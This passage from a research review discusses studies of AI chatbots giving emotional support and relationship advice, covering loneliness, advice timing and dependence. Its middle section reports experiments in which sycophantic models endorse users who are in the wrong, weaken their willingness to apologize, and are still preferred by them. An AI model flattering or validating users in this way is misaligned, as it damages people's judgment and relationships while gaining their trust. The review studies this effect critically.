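Two sympathetic agents scored 0.29 points higher than two informative ones, but individual ratings varied so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The test across all five groups gave p = 0.087, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, although Hu and colleagues say it supports their hypothesis. This p-value is probably too low, because most people took part in two sessions, one about anger and one about fear, and the analysis treated these as coming from different people.

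The difference was clearer in how connected people felt to the agents. People felt 0.76 points less connected when both agents were emotional, and 1.22 points less connected when both were informational, than they did with the pair that had no special instructions. So people seem to want sympathy and information together, and to miss sympathy more than information.

Swapping the two agents' roles made almost no difference (5.01 against 4.90). If Agent 1 usually spoke first, this suggests that the order of comfort and advice hardly matters within a single round. In Feng's experiments on human advice, questions helped only when they came before the advice. The two results wouldn't conflict, because the emotional agents' job was to comfort people, not to find out more. Neither kind of agent was a good substitute for reply B.

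*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested how chatbots with different instructions affected loneliness. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, a deliberately useless bot had no effect, a helpful bot without empathy reduced loneliness slightly, and an empathetic bot reduced it most. This fits the pattern in Hu's ratings, although an empathetic bot may give just as much advice as an unempathetic one.

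The relief may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year university students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot eased negative mood but was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely.

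### Amanda's ten exchanges before advice

Amanda is a GPT-4o chatbot for relationship problems whose instructions call for almost the opposite of premature problem-solving. It is supposed to reflect what the client says, ask one question at a time, and give no advice until after at least ten interactions. Suggestions should come near the end, once Amanda has enough information about the issue to personalize them.

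*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people with a relationship problem to talk to Amanda or do a writing exercise. People in the writing group described a recent disagreement, then considered how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it, and how they could take that view themselves in the next two weeks. Both activities took up to about half an hour. The analysis covered 258 people, and 240 of them answered again two weeks later.

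| Average score | Amanda: before, after, 2 weeks later | Writing: before, after, 2 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Distress about the problem | 3.92, 3.57, 3.20 | 3.50, 3.37, 2.82 |
| Severity of the problem | 4.29, 3.84, 3.56 | 3.97, 3.61, 3.40 |
| Relationship satisfaction | 15.89, 16.30, 16.46 | 16.58, 16.75, 16.95 |
| General wellbeing | 4.08, 4.11, 4.30 | 4.14, 4.15, 4.32 |

Both groups improved on nearly every measure, by almost the same amount. Distress fell by 0.72 points with Amanda and 0.68 with writing. General wellbeing hardly changed on the day but was higher two weeks later in both groups. Amanda did better over time on only one measure, a pattern in which one partner makes demands and the other withdraws, and that advantage had disappeared by the follow-up.

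Neither activity explains all of the improvement. People joined the study because they had a current problem, and some of those problems would have eased in two weeks anyway. Vowels and colleagues had no untreated group, so they could not estimate how many. They also excluded dropouts, who may have been the least satisfied.

Participants gave Amanda a high score, 4.75 out of 6, on a six-item working alliance questionnaire, but they improved no more than people who wrote alone. The alliance might still have helped Amanda's users, while writing helped the other group in a different way. But a developer who had only the alliance score would probably have expected Amanda's users to improve more.

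The trial doesn't show whether holding back advice helped users, because Amanda had the same instructions for every user. Comparing it with a second version that gave advice in its first reply would have tested this directly. The transcripts might offer some clues, because conversations varied in length. They averaged 27 interactions, but at least one ended after seven, before Amanda was supposed to suggest anything. The researchers coded the transcripts for qualities such as empathy, exploration and collaborative solutions, but not for the turn in which advice began.

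One study of a single session was more encouraging. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one conversation with a chatbot designed to change people's beliefs about a breakup produced a lasting fall in distress, with a follow-up after seven days. Right after the session, 61.7% of users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the control group, who only answered survey questions in an app. Amanda was compared with a tested writing exercise, and the AI Security Institute's advice with an enjoyable chat, both of which are harder to outperform.

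### When assistants validate instead

If an assistant offers agreement in place of quick solutions, users may like it better and still be worse off.

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published the best-known evidence in *Science* in 2026, and Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* summarizes it. The researchers first compared how 11 language models and people responded to requests for personal advice, including posts by Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. More than 2,400 participants then discussed a conflict, either their own or one from Reddit, with a sycophantic or a less sycophantic AI.

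People who talked to the sycophantic AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They rated the two AIs as equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice the sycophancy. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers a possible explanation for these effects. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view.

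These are intentions about apologizing, measured right after a conversation, and some people may later act differently from what they said.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants in the three AI groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks about subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral version presented several points of view without taking sides.

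| Outcome | Sycophantic against neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social interactions, from 1 to 7 | 5.51 against 5.70 |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 against 0.56 points |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI for advice | 0.37 points weaker |
| Feeling understood by other people | no clear difference |
| Time spent with other people | no clear difference |
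| Emotional wellbeing | no clear difference |

The sycophantic AI made people feel better right after each conversation, but it did not improve their emotional wellbeing over time. They also became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, even though they spent as much time with them as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised the standard by which people judged those interactions. Friends seemed as understanding as ever, but the AI now seemed nearly as understanding and took less effort.

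The fall in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome. They also chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, so that agreement could do harm. Agreement would presumably be safer when the user's plans are harmless. But the AI kept no memory between conversations, and an assistant that remembers its users might have stronger effects.

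In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is a problem for both preference-based training and alliance scores, because both would probably favour the sycophantic version.

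The two teams' findings differ on one point. Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional study with 1,099 people and found that one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's team found that people became surer they were right and less willing to make amends. However, the teams asked different questions and used different comparisons. Ibrahim's neutral AI avoided challenging anyone, so that comparison shows the effect of adding agreement. If Cheng's less sycophantic AI sometimes told people they were wrong, the challenge could explain part of the difference in that study.

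### Weeks of personal conversations

A single conversation may be too short to affect anyone's life. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to an AI ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the others, and ate more dinners alone.

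Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that people in a study of 12,365 participants found the conversations pleasant but spent less time in person with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone.

This is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can lower wellbeing, because the experiment is large, randomized and measures ordinary life. But the instructions may have caused some of the harm. Many participants would not have chosen to discuss their private life every day, and having to find something personal to say for four weeks could make anyone dwell on their troubles. The control group had no similar task, such as keeping a diary. The researchers also didn't vary how the AI replied, so the results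 can't show whether too much advice, too much agreement or just the time spent was responsible.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from using more than 30 AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Its members also saw more people in person (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10). Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The longer break had no clear effect on emotional state or general wellbeing at either point.

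Emotional support from ChatGPT can explain very little of this, because only 3.2% of the conversations participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most people used it for practical tasks. When asked how the break had affected their social lives, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. So even welcome, well-timed advice may leave users with less social contact. For example, if the exam user gets a good study timetable from an assistant, they have one less reason to ring the sister who once failed the same exam.

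People knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable. The other group's one-day break reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The follow-up covered only 442 of the 625 participants.

The experiments' results are more consistent for social life than for mood. Zhao's and Ibrahim's teams both found changes in how people related to others, but not in their general or emotional wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes another month-long experiment, which varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user and whether they talked about emotional or political subjects. Zhao and colleagues cite it as another study that found little evidence of a change in psychological wellbeing. The French experiment did find such changes, perhaps because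 it was much larger and could detect smaller effects.

### Dependence

Researchers use "dependence" to mean several things. In the title of Cheng's paper, it refers to trusting an AI more and wanting to use it again, as people might with a good dentist. A stricter meaning would be that people find it hard to stop using the AI, or lose the ability or wish to manage without help.

There is reasonable evidence that using AI for support makes people want more of it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first.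 In a 28-day study that Shi's team ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only if the conversations were personal.

A change in whom users prefer to talk to can be sensible, for example if they have found that an assistant is useful at two in the morning. The change becomes worrying if they stop talking to people who could help more.

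Surveys of people who use chatbots for company suggest that doing so sometimes lowers their wellbeing, but can't easily separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, found that sustained use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, concludes that dependence and the replacement of human contact are documented in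 some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured how much of either is caused by AI in the whole population.

Zhao's experiment provides some evidence on the stricter meaning. Two weeks after the break, people who had gone without AI for longer reported spending less time with it than the others, but the ChatGPT usage data that some participants shared showed no clear difference. Their scores for problematic use were not significantly lower. All participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the most dependent users.

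The same people reported feeling more competent and more in control of their own choices, by 0.18 standard deviations each. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the worry behind the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, that ready-made answers weaken people's confidence in their own solutions. The differences appeared only at the follow-up, not when the break ended. They may have taken time to develop, or they may reflect which participants answered the follow-up.
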